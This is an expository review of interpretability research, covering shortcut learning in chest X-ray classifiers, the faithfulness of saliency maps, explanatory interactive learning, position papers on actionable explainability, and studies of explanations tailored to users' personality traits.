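# Explanations tailored to the user and feedback that improves the model: open directions in interpretability research

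## Explanations, their readers, and the loop back to the model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. It is needed because neural networks learn their behaviour through training rather than following rules that people wrote. Training adjusts millions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs fit the training examples, and people can learn almost nothing by reading those numbers. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the abbreviation to 2004 and note that it caught on after DARPA, the US defence research agency, published a paper on the subject.

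In much interpretability research, a model makes a prediction, a method explains it, and the person only reads the explanation. Researchers have proposed tailoring explanations to the reader and their situation, and letting readers correct explanations in a way that also improves the model. Both proposals rest on a few concepts that are easiest to see in a single example.

### A classifier that relies on a hospital's tag

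Suppose two hospitals pool their chest X-rays to train a pneumonia classifier, a model that estimates the probability of pneumonia from an image. One hospital treats many very sick patients, and its technicians put a small tag in the corner of every image. In the pooled data, the tag and pneumonia tend to appear together. Training favours correct predictions whatever they are based on, so the classifier learns to rely on the tag. The tag is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Many papers call such a pattern a confounder.

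The example simplifies a real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. When tested on one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

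The corner tag comes from a different network in the same study, which the researchers trained to identify the hospital rather than to find pneumonia. It was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and heat maps showed that it had picked up a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Most regions of the image were also enough, each on its own, to identify the hospital. Real shortcuts are often spread out like this, and the tag in the simplified classifier is unusually easy to point to.

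Ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test images often contain the same misleading correlation as the training images, so accuracy stays high. Newer models seem susceptible too. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, examined a medical model that learns from images and text. They found patterns consistent with reliance on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. They urge caution about this result, partly because three of the five images they checked by eye contained a drain that was not labeled.

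### Ways of explaining a prediction

When the classifier outputs "pneumonia" for a patient and a radiologist wants to know why, she will usually get a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

The most common kind is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. One way to get the scores is to cover a patch of the X-ray, run the classifier again and see how much the probability changes. Another is to calculate from the network's internals how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn over the image, typically as a heat map. For the classifier in the example, an accurate saliency map would be bright in the corner and dark over the lungs.

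A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output. For example, without the tag, the model would have classified this X-ray as "no pneumonia".

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied both approaches to COVID-19 classifiers. Their saliency maps often highlighted laterality markers, the symbols that mark left and right on an X-ray, which differed in style between the positive and negative image collections. For the counterfactuals, they trained a second network to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers.

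All of these are local explanations, which explain one prediction, whereas a global explanation describes the whole model. People easily draw global conclusions from local explanations. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a hospital watermark on COVID-19 X-rays. Someone who sees the watermark highlighted in one map will assume the model relies on it in every image that has one. That may well be true, but one map is not enough to show it.

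### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually relies on. Suppose the saliency map for the tag-reliant classifier highlights the lower left lung. The radiologist may find it convincing because that is where she would have looked herself. But her agreement only shows that the map fits her medical knowledge, not that it matches the classifier, which is responding to the tag in the corner.

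To find out how often attribution methods go wrong, researchers need models for which they already know what drives the predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models for *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. For one task, estimating bone age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of all children before puberty. They then checked that the model relied on the tag by adding it to images the model had placed in other age groups and counting how many switched to "pre-puberty". A model counted as reliant if more than 85% switched. For comparison, they used normal models in which fewer than 10% switched.

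When the tag was present and the model relied on it, the four attribution methods the researchers tried did reasonably well. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, and average similarity ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps for the normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer looking at such a map could easily conclude that a sound model relied on the tag.

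Images without the tag had nothing in the corner for a map to mark. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from reliant and normal models on these images and concluded that the methods gave no reliable warning. Their results are a little less clear-cut, because the similarity for three of the four methods was only 0.35 to 0.39. That is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But an engineer would not normally have a clean copy of the model to compare against, and a difference between two maps would not show that a tag was the cause.

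The same researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a classifier for deployment. This part of the study used pictures of dogs instead of X-rays. Participants who had not heard about possible shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any type of explanation. Among those who had, the only group that did used a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

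A more direct check is to change the suspected feature and watch the output. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Somebody has to suspect the marker before running this kind of test, and a saliency map can still help them notice it.

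### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The question "Why did the classifier output pneumonia?" is about a model, and the answer is the tag in the corner of the image. "Why does pneumonia cause fever?" is about the world, so the answer, which involves the immune system, would be the same if nobody had built the classifier.

Explanations of a model and explanations of the world are easy to confuse when they are written in fluent prose. The radiologist might read, "Pneumonia often appears as a white patch in the lung." This is fine as a statement about medicine but false as an account of why this classifier produced this output. Faithfulness applies only to explanations of a model, while an explanation of the world needs to be true and, ideally, to teach the reader something.

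The distinction matters because studies of tailored explanations test both kinds. If an explanation written for beginners helps them understand fever, that is evidence about teaching, but it is little evidence about whether the same tailoring would help anyone understand a classifier, let alone notice that the classifier relies on a tag.

### What "context" can mean

Researchers have long wanted to suit explanations to the reader's context. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) trace this goal through four decades of research and find it remarkable that most proposed systems still give everyone the same generic explanation. They use "context" to cover the reader's expertise and goals as well as the surrounding environment.

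Expertise affects which words and images make sense to a reader. A radiologist can interpret a heat map over a lung that a patient probably cannot. Role also matters, because people with similar knowledge may be responsible for different decisions. The radiologist has to decide about one patient, while an engineer has to decide whether to release the model. Even the same person's goals can change. The radiologist may want to check a diagnosis one day and learn which kinds of X-ray the classifier gets wrong the next.

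The effect of an explanation can also depend on its timing. Mueller and colleagues describe work by Lamia Alam, one of the group, on a simulated diagnosis system. Explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or the diagnosis was changing. Explaining every routine X-ray might therefore achieve very little.

To adapt to any of this, a system needs a user model, which represents what a user knows, wants or misunderstands. A mental model, by contrast, is the user's own picture of how the AI system behaves. A radiologist who believes that the classifier examines the lungs has a wrong mental model, even if the system has recorded her expertise accurately. One way to test a mental model is to measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the AI model's output on new inputs after seeing its explanations. Someone who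 understands the tag's role should be able to predict how the output changes when the tag is removed.

Tailoring also carries a risk. Mueller and colleagues warn that an explanation can persuade people without increasing their understanding, and that whatever makes explanations persuasive can also build unearned trust in a system. A system that learned what radiologists like to hear might cite the lungs even when its prediction depended on the tag. Vocabulary, detail and timing can reasonably vary with the reader, but the explanation still has to mention the tag.

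### The four-step loop

Once the radiologist knows about the tag, she will want to correct the model. The usual way is to correct its labels, but if the patient really has pneumonia, the output is right and there is no label to fix, even though the reason is wrong.

One response to this problem is explanatory interactive learning (XIL), in which a user inspects and corrects the model's explanations, and the corrections update the model. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) divide the process into four steps: Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise.

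- Select: the system chooses X-rays to show the radiologist. It can do this at random or by a rule, such as picking the images on which the classifier is least certain. (That rule could backfire here, since a classifier that relies on the tag may be very certain about tagged images.)
- Explain: for each image, the system presents the prediction together with an explanation, commonly a saliency map.
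- Obtain: the radiologist checks both. If the prediction is right but the map is bright over the tag, she leaves the label alone and marks the corner as irrelevant. Her marking is a feedback mask, which tells the system which parts of the input the model should not, or should, rely on.
- Revise: the system trains the model again using the correction. Some methods add a right-reason loss, a training penalty that grows when the explanation puts weight on the parts she marked as irrelevant. Others add new training examples, such as copies of the X-ray with the same label and something else in the corner.

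The loop then starts again with new images, and continues until the model is good enough or the budget for feedback runs out.

Friedrich and colleagues point out that users generally find it easier to say what is irrelevant than what is relevant. A user can quickly rule out the corner of an image, but outlining the signs of pneumonia takes expertise. Rewarding the model for using the lungs also may not stop it from using the tag, since it could use both.

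The loop depends heavily on faithful explanations. If the saliency map misses the tag, the radiologist has no reason to mark it. If the map highlights a tag that the model ignores, as happened in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, she spends time correcting a fault that does not exist.

### What feedback changes

"The system takes user feedback" can describe three quite different things.

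Feedback can change the explanation without changing the model. If the radiologist asks for simpler wording, or for a counterfactual instead of a heat map, and gets it, the classifier still outputs "pneumonia" and still relies on the tag. Schwalbe and Finzel similarly distinguish exploring a model through interactive explanations from adapting the system itself.

Feedback can change a single output, as when the radiologist overrules the classifier and records "no pneumonia" for this patient. That may be the most important thing to do for the patient, but it doesn't change how the classifier will handle the next tagged X-ray. Some systems apply a standing rule to the model's outputs, which *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) lists as post-processing. Such a rule can correct many outputs at once, but it also leaves the model unchanged.

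Finally, feedback can change the model's parameters, and so its behaviour on patients nobody has discussed yet. Retraining with a feedback mask does this, and so does EluciDebug, an early email-sorting system that Teso and colleagues describe. Its users directly raise or lower the weight the model gives to particular words.

Editing one record and teaching the model can look the same to the user, because both may begin with a click on the same button marked "wrong". Teso and colleagues repeat two older design principles, that a system should always honour feedback and that it should tell users what effect their feedback has had. A radiologist who thinks she is teaching the classifier when she is only editing one record will wrongly expect the classifier to improve.

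Even when the parameters change, someone has to check that they changed in the right way. In a test of *Attri-Net* (2024), a chest X-ray model with explanations built into its design, researchers added the tag "CXR-ROOM1" to training images of patients with enlarged hearts. The tag appeared in the model's global explanation and disappeared after retraining with guidance. The researchers took this as a sign that the new model depended less on the tag. Adding the tag to new X-rays and checking how the output changes would be a more direct test, because it does not rely on the explanation being faithful.

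## Who proposes these directions, and what practitioners report

Proposals for tailored explanations and user feedback often appear in surveys and position papers. In one of the broadest, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), researchers from computer science, philosophy, psychology and other fields compiled 27 open problems in XAI into what they called a manifesto. Three of the problems concern fitting explanations to different people, domains and goals. For example, a data scientist may want to make a lending model more accurate, while a regulator wants to know whether it is fair and a rejected applicant wants to know why they were turned down.

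Longo and colleagues suggest letting users define the concepts that an explanation uses and refine explanations through interaction. They point out that most people can see what is wrong when a heat map over a photo of a horse highlights a copyright watermark, but that a heat map over several signals recorded over time is much harder to interpret. They suggest translating that kind of heat map into a more readable form. They are more cautious about using explanations to improve models, because post-hoc explanations can change after a tiny change to the input and can differ between methods. The group proposed these as ideas for research and did not test them.

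By 2025, language models had made some of this easier to imagine, since they can turn technical output into ordinary prose. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025) surveyed this use in *LLMs for Explainable AI* and called for further work, including on automated feedback. They propose that the system track which explanations people find useful and where they ask for clarification, because interviews and questionnaires are too slow for a system with millions of users. If users of a financial app keep asking what "market volatility" means, the app could start adding a definition or a chart. Bilal and colleagues also want explanations to link text with visuals, such as a heat map over a medical image next to a written account of the diagnosis.

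In these mostly hypothetical examples, feedback changes the explanation but not the model. Tracking users' reactions would also miss an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful, since few users would ask for clarification.

### What researchers publish

In 2026, two groups published position papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, on why so little explainability research reaches practice. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers keep inventing methods before settling what the explanations are for and how to judge them. They support this with surveys of the literature and of people who use the methods.

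To survey the literature, they searched the abstracts of papers from the ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR conferences for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining models and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 selected. The questions covered what each paper claims, not whether the claims are correct.

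By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% tested faithfulness. Only 11% formally defined explainability, and only 11% included a study with real users. Just 18% claimed to study interactive explanations, which any feedback loop requires.

Most of the papers (76%) claimed a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model or finding a spurious correlation. This fits less well with the complaint that explanations rarely influence real work. But only 11% had a user study, so at least 65% claimed a benefit without one.

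These numbers are rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the language model's answers by hand on 25 randomly chosen items and agreed with 88% of them. With so few items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and each of the 20 questions got little more than one check on average. The text also gives the period as 2023–2024, but the appendix lists ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025.

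A bigger problem is that the sample includes more than the post-hoc methods the paper mainly criticizes. According to the appendix, 50% of the papers are about models that are interpretable by design, and only 25% are about post-hoc explanations of opaque models. The sample also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) found 100 relevant articles for their review of user studies on explainability, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, though they note that most explanation interfaces are still static.

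### What practitioners report

The second survey covered 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanation methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked each of them about a recent project and let them choose several answers to many of the questions. Fifteen people (44.1%) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users, and 13 (38.2%) had had trouble fitting the methods into their existing workflow or system. (The paper later says that this last group "could not" integrate explanations, which is stronger than the answer they chose.)

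Respondents most often checked explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge (44.1%), which cannot show that an explanation is faithful. About a third used a quantitative measure, and 11.8% ran a user study. Almost a quarter did not evaluate correctness, and most of those assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations.

Respondents also chose their methods largely for convenience. Just over half cited ease of use or good documentation and 47.1% cited popularity, while 29.4% cited rigorous research. Feature attribution was the most popular type of explanation, but its 24 users named 16 different methods.

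Most respondents were nevertheless satisfied, with 44.1% saying the methods had helped significantly and another 32.4% saying they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues take this as a sign of unrealised potential, but warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They also cite Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Someone who does not know how to check an explanation is also poorly placed to judge whether it helped.

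Of the 34 respondents, 70.6% worked in academia and only 17.6% in industry, so these figures are not reliable evidence about industry. Even in a random sample, 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 61%.

The researchers excluded nine other respondents, who had used only models that are interpretable by design. Three of the nine reported trouble checking explanations, three reported trouble communicating them and three reported trouble with integration. The sample is small, but these answers suggest that switching to interpretable models would not remove these difficulties.

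None of the difficulties on the questionnaire involved sending corrections back to a model. The survey is therefore some evidence that people struggle to check and communicate explanations, but not direct evidence that they lack a way to give feedback.

### The translation gap

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue for feedback because explanations leave a *translation gap* between what people want from a model and the technical change that would achieve it. Their example is the request that a language model not output unsafe text. The request is clear enough, but it does not identify which part of the system to change, who may change it or how the change will spread.

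The same gap appears if the radiologist complains that the classifier should ignore the tag. An engineer could crop the corner out of every X-ray, which changes the input. She could retrain the classifier with a feedback mask, which changes its parameters. Or she could send every tagged image to a human, which changes neither. The radiologist probably has no authority to do any of this, and the company that sold the classifier may have no right to train on the hospital's images. Even after retraining, the classifier might ignore this tag but still respond to another hospital's.

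Moshkovitz and colleagues write that most explanation methods reveal something about a model without specifying what the reader can change. They contrast this with research on human-computer interaction, which has long treated transparency and control as connected, partly because explanations without control can frustrate people. Even developers with full access to a model may gain little control from an explanation. For example, attempts to steer language models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, have done worse than simpler methods.

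As a remedy, they propose a role-aware feedback pipeline. Its designers would specify what each kind of user may modify and how a user's correction reaches the explanation or the model. A developer might be able to change parameters or training data, while a medical expert might be able to impose a safety constraint without retraining anything. Users could flag bad behaviour or specify the reasoning they want, and the system would update repeatedly. Moshkovitz and colleagues think simple mechanisms can also work, such as showing several counterfactual explanations and letting the user select the decision logic that fits their goals.

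XIL already covers part of this, because it defines how a feedback mask enters the model's training. But it usually assumes that the person drawing the mask is entitled to change the model for everyone else. Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider earlier interactive systems too simple for the complex feedback that modern models need. They have not built an alternative pipeline, and they list designing one among the open problems.

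They answer several objections to their call for foundations. One is that many existing methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them instead of building theory around them. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and evaluations for future methods, rather than theorems about current ones. Another objection is that quick, informal methods can help practitioners now. They reply that neglecting foundations is shortsighted, but this is mostly a prediction. The satisfied respondents in their own survey give the objection some support.

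Critics can also point to deep learning, where working methods came long before theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues respond that deep learning researchers could track their progress by predictive performance, whereas explainability researchers have no such clear measure.

That reply is persuasive for explanations that people only read, but weaker for feedback that retrains a model, because researchers can measure whether the retrained model still relies on the shortcut.

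### From an insight to an action

The other position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), covers interpretability research more generally. It defines research as actionable if it produces insights about an AI model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. If people delay a classifier's release because they learned that it relies on a tag, the delay counts as an action, but learning about the tag does not.

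Orgad and colleagues grade actionability along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely researchers describe the action, from a vague remark that a finding "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. Advice to mask the corner of every X-ray and retrain the model would be concrete but not validated until somebody tried it. One study they rate highly on both dimensions is by Schut and colleagues (2025), who extracted new chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero and found that human players could learn them.

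Several barriers keep most research from getting that far. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that anyone can use it, while reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Many experiments use small models and simplified tasks, and many lack rigorous comparisons with simple alternatives such as rewriting the prompt. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

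Another barrier is that most interpretability methods require access to a model's parameters and internal activity, which companies often keep private. This also limits feedback. For example, a hospital that can only send images to a company's classifier cannot add a right-reason loss to the classifier's training.

Orgad and colleagues end with a checklist for researchers:

1. Define the specific problem that the research should eventually help solve.
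2. Identify the audience, such as developers, practitioners or policymakers.
3. Propose concrete decisions or interventions.
4. Where possible, carry out the proposed action and show its effects.
5. Test it in realistic settings, including large models and real data.
6. Check that it beats standard alternatives, works across models, leaves unrelated abilities intact and gives the audience a useful explanation.

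This checklist includes tailoring because different audiences need different explanations. A clinician, for example, needs an explanation in medical terms, while a policymaker needs a summary of the whole system. Feedback is less prominent. Orgad and colleagues mention that engineers may learn of faults from a clinician's complaints about unreliable explanations, but a method could satisfy the whole checklist without giving the clinician any way to complain.

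Some researchers reject actionability as a goal. David Bau, whom Orgad and colleagues cite, defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that not all work needs an immediate application. They also concede that many lines of interpretability research still lack decisive evidence that they outperform the alternatives.

### Measuring the value of an explanation

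An experiment that follows this checklist can still be hard to interpret. If an explanation barely improves people's decisions, the explanation may be bad, or the task may have left little room for improvement. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, argues that researchers can distinguish these possibilities with existing tools.

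She starts by defining the task as a decision problem, which has five parts:

- the state, which is the unknown fact that matters
- the actions available to the person
- the signal, which is the information the person sees
- the scoring rule, which gives a score to each combination of action and state
- the information model, which is the true joint probability distribution of signals and states.

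In her example, an auditor has to decide whether a language model's training data included toxic comments. The auditor can flag the model or not, and scores 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The signal consists of a prompt, the model's continuation and a description of the most active SAE features.

Researchers can then calculate two benchmarks. One is the best average score that anyone could get from knowing only how common each state is. The other is the best average score that an ideal decision-maker could get by also using the signal. The difference is the value of the information. If *a* is the action, *s* the state, *v* the signal and *u* the score, then

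$$\text{value} = E_v\left[\max_a E[u(a,s)\mid v]\right] - \max_a E[u(a,s)].$$

Suppose 30% of the classifiers an engineer audits rely on a tag. If she always answers "no tag", she is right 70% of the time. If perfect use of the signal would raise this to 74%, even an excellent explanation can add only four percentage points, so the task is a poor test. If perfect use would raise it to 95%, a disappointing result is much more informative.

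Hullman concludes from this that, for the kinds of explanation researchers typically study, changing the explanation method does not change the upper benchmark. An explanation is calculated from the model and its input, so an ideal decision-maker who already has that information learns nothing new from it. Real people do learn from explanations because they cannot extract everything from the raw information themselves.

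The conclusion depends on what the signal includes. Two classifiers may both output "pneumonia" for the same X-ray, one because of the lungs and the other because of the tag. An auditor who sees only the image and the output cannot tell them apart, but could with a faithful saliency map. The explanation then adds information, unless the benchmark already assumes full access to the classifier.

Hullman also points out that researchers running user studies often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then evaluate them with another. A radiologist told only to be accurate may treat all errors alike. If the researchers later count a missed pneumonia as ten times worse than a false alarm, her decisions will look poor even if she did what they asked. To avoid this, researchers should at least tell participants the possible states and actions, the scoring rule and how common each state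 is.

Asking participants for probabilities as well as decisions can help locate a failure. If the engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that a classifier relies on the tag but approves it anyway, she understood the evidence and failed to act on it. If she puts the chance at 30% after seeing a map that clearly highlights the tag, she probably missed what the map showed.

Researchers still have to choose which decision to study, and Hullman accepts that this choice is subjective. The decision problem can include the results of feedback. For example, she suggests that the state could be whether a fix based on SAE findings reduces toxic output in new tests. For the X-ray classifier, researchers could retrain one copy with masks from radiologists who saw the saliency maps and another with masks from radiologists who saw only the images. The difference in accuracy on untagged X-rays would show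 how much the maps contributed.

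## Explanations fitted to personal traits: a tutoring system and a comment filter

Tailoring explanations requires deciding which differences between people matter. Expertise and role are obvious candidates, but some researchers have studied finer differences, such as personality. For example, if people who dislike mental effort ignore long explanations, perhaps a system should present those explanations to them differently. Two research groups have tested ideas like this on users and reached very different conclusions about whether they are worth pursuing.

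### A tutor that explains its hints

Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia works with the ACSP applet, a program that teaches students an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems. In these problems, several variables need values that satisfy a set of rules, such as scheduling university exams so that no student has two at once. The algorithm repeatedly removes values that cannot satisfy a rule. Students explore the algorithm on a diagram, using buttons to step through a problem, solve it automatically or start again.

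The applet gives a hint when a student seems to be using these tools badly. Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, describe how it decides. An algorithm sorted 110 earlier students into two groups, who used the applet differently and learned different amounts. It then extracted rules describing the typical behaviour of each group, such as "frequently resetting" for the students who learned less. Each rule has a weight that reflects how well it distinguishes the groups. These rules are the core of the applet's user model. After every action by a new student, the applet calculates a score for each group:

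$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total weight of the group's rules that the student matches}}{\text{total weight of all the group's rules}}$$

In one example, a student matches none of the rules for higher learners but matches rules for lower learners with a combined weight of 432 out of 1,383. The student scores 0 for higher learners and 0.31 for lower learners, so the applet classifies the student as a lower learner. It then ranks the possible hints by the weights of the rules behind them and advises the student to use the reset button less.

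A student who wonders why a hint appeared can click a button under it to open the first of six pages of text and diagrams. Three pages explain why the student received the hint, why the applet predicts low learning and why it uses these rules. The other three explain how it calculated the scores, chose the hint and ranked the alternatives. Because the applet relies on explicit rules, the pages can show its actual calculation, so faithfulness is less of a worry than with a saliency map. They leave some things out, including most of the process that produced the rules.

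To test the explanations, Conati and colleagues recruited 72 students and gave some of them a version of the applet without the button. They excluded 25 students who never received a hint and six who had the button but never used it, which left 24 students with explanations and 17 without. Those with explanations trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to have them again. But they did not learn significantly more: their scores rose by an average of 49% of the marks they had missed on a first test, compared with 45% in the other group. Excluding the six students may have made the explanations look more effective than they were, since the comparison group probably still included people who would have ignored them.

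The researchers also measured 11 characteristics of each student, including personality, curiosity, reading proficiency and visual memory, and three of them made a difference. Students with a low need for cognition, who are less inclined towards demanding mental work, spent less time looking at the explanations. Students low in conscientiousness (roughly, self-discipline) tended to learn more with explanations than without, while highly conscientious students tended to learn less. Good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, whereas weaker readers found them more confusing.

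These results are only suggestive, because Conati and colleagues tested the characteristics one at a time and corrected for the number of outcomes but not for the number of characteristics. If none of the 11 characteristics had any real effect on how much explanations help learning, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold would be about 43% (1 − 0.95<sup>11</sup>, treating the tests as independent). The result for conscientiousness (p = 0.035) could easily be due to chance.

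### Opening the explanation automatically

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, used these findings to design and test a version of the applet for students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. Based on the first study, these students would benefit from the explanations but tend not to read them.

Bahel and colleagues kept the content of the explanations and changed only the delivery. The first page now opened automatically beside the hint. If a student tried to close it within 27 seconds, a box described the value of reading explanations and asked if the student still wanted to close it. The 27-second limit was the median time that students with a high need for cognition had spent in the first study.

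The researchers recruited 39 students who scored below the first study's median on both traits. They gave 23 of them the new version and 16 the original. Three of the 23 received no hints, so the researchers compared 20 students with 16.

The new version clearly increased use. Of the 20 students who had it, 14 went on to further pages by choice. Of the 16 with the original, seven opened the first page and only three went further. An eye tracker showed that students with the new version looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with less than seven seconds in the other group. The automatic opening probably deserves the credit, because seven of the ten students who saw the warning box dismissed it. (Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on the explanations during an earlier visit, so the warning made little sense for them.)

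Students with the new version gained 70% of the marks available to them, compared with 20% for students with the original, a difference of almost three standard deviations. Opening a window automatically seems unlikely to have so large an effect. The pages explain why the applet gave a hint, not how the algorithm works, so they could only improve learning indirectly, perhaps by persuading students to take the hints seriously. The groups were small, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

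Bahel and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.5 between attention to explanations and learning across all the students. This adds little evidence that attention improved learning. One group was higher on both, so combining the groups would produce a correlation even if attention made no difference within either group. Two students with the original version spent exceptionally long on the later pages and learned very little.

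The evidence on understanding is weaker. Students with the new version agreed more strongly that they understood why they received hints in general, but the difference for specific hints was not significant. Both measures are self-reports, and the written test covered the algorithm rather than the applet's reasoning. Students also seemed to find the automatic explanations more distracting and confusing, but these differences were not significant.

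A bigger limitation is that everyone in the trial scored low on both traits, so the new way of delivering explanations may be better for everybody. Three of the nine students who never opened an explanation said they hadn't noticed the button, which is a problem with the design more than with their personalities. To test tailoring, the researchers would also have to give both versions to students who score high on the traits and see whether the advantage shrinks or reverses. The first study gives some reason to expect a reversal among conscientious students, but only because of the result that could easily be luck.

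### A comment filter and 149 reviewers

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked whether research on personal traits is a "rabbit hole". They recruited 149 people online, aged 18 to 67, most of whom had little experience with AI. Participants spent 20 minutes checking comments that a classifier had labeled toxic or non-toxic, while imagining they worked for a social media company.

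For each comment, the interface highlighted the ten words with the most influence on the label and showed their weights in a bar chart. The weights came from LIME, a feature attribution method that estimates each word's influence by testing many altered versions of the text. The explanations were often very simple. In one comment, one swear word had a weight of 0.829 and the next word had 0.030. Participants could change the label, adjust a word's weight or add a word that the explanation had missed. The researchers logged these suggestions to study how people engaged with the system.

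They compared eight characteristics with four outcomes. The characteristics were age, gender, experience with AI and the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The outcomes were:

- engagement, which they took from the logs
- trust, from eight statements that participants rated
- perceived understanding, a single rating from 1 to 5
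- actual understanding, from 12 questions worth 15 marks in total.

Some of the 12 questions measured something close to simulatability, such as whether people could predict which label the system might give a comment containing certain words. Others tested whether people understood the interface.

Only age and openness were significantly related to actual understanding, both negatively. On average, participants scored about 1.1 marks lower for every 20 years of age and about half a mark lower for each extra point on the seven-point openness scale. Together, age and the five personality traits accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores. None of the characteristics predicted engagement, and their links with trust and perceived understanding were weak or absent.

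It would be strange if people who are more curious and open to new ideas understood less. Nimmo and colleagues suspect a measurement problem, since their personality test has only ten questions and is known to be less reliable for openness. If the openness result is set aside, only the result for age remains.

The same study found almost no correlation (0.014) between perceived and actual understanding. People who felt that they understood the classifier did no better on the questions than people who felt lost. This is a good reason to be careful with the self-reports in the tutoring trial.

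### The case against fine-grained traits

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users may be more alike than different. They think researchers should first work out the needs of larger groups, such as data scientists, subject experts and regulators. They also think personal traits appeal to researchers partly because they are convenient. Recruitment platforms supply data on many of them, and researchers can easily point to a trait when asked why one system worked better than another.

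They also raise two practical problems. Users would have to fill in a questionnaire, which only seems worthwhile for a system they use repeatedly. And even if a designer knows that older people understand an explanation less well, nobody has worked out what explanation would work better for them. Other researchers have detected some traits from the way people use an interface, which gives Conati and colleagues a partial answer to the first problem but doesn't help with the second.

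### Whether the findings conflict

The two lines of research conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they mostly cover different traits. Nimmo and colleagues measured only one of the three characteristics that were important in the tutoring system, conscientiousness. It had a weak negative correlation with actual understanding (−0.198), but this was no longer significant once they accounted for age and the other personality traits. They did not measure reading proficiency or need for cognition, though they describe earlier findings on need for cognition as promising.

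The tasks also demanded very different amounts of effort. The students were learning an unfamiliar algorithm, and they had to read several pages of explanations to learn about a second unfamiliar system. The comment reviewers only had to look at coloured words that were already on the screen. A trait like need for cognition should matter more when an explanation takes work to find and read.

Conati and colleagues describe two music recommendation studies by Millecamp and colleagues that provide some evidence for this. When people had to open the explanations themselves, their need for cognition influenced how the explanations affected their confidence in the playlists they made. When the explanations were always visible, that influence disappeared. A designer could reasonably conclude that it is better to always show everyone the explanations and skip the personality test.

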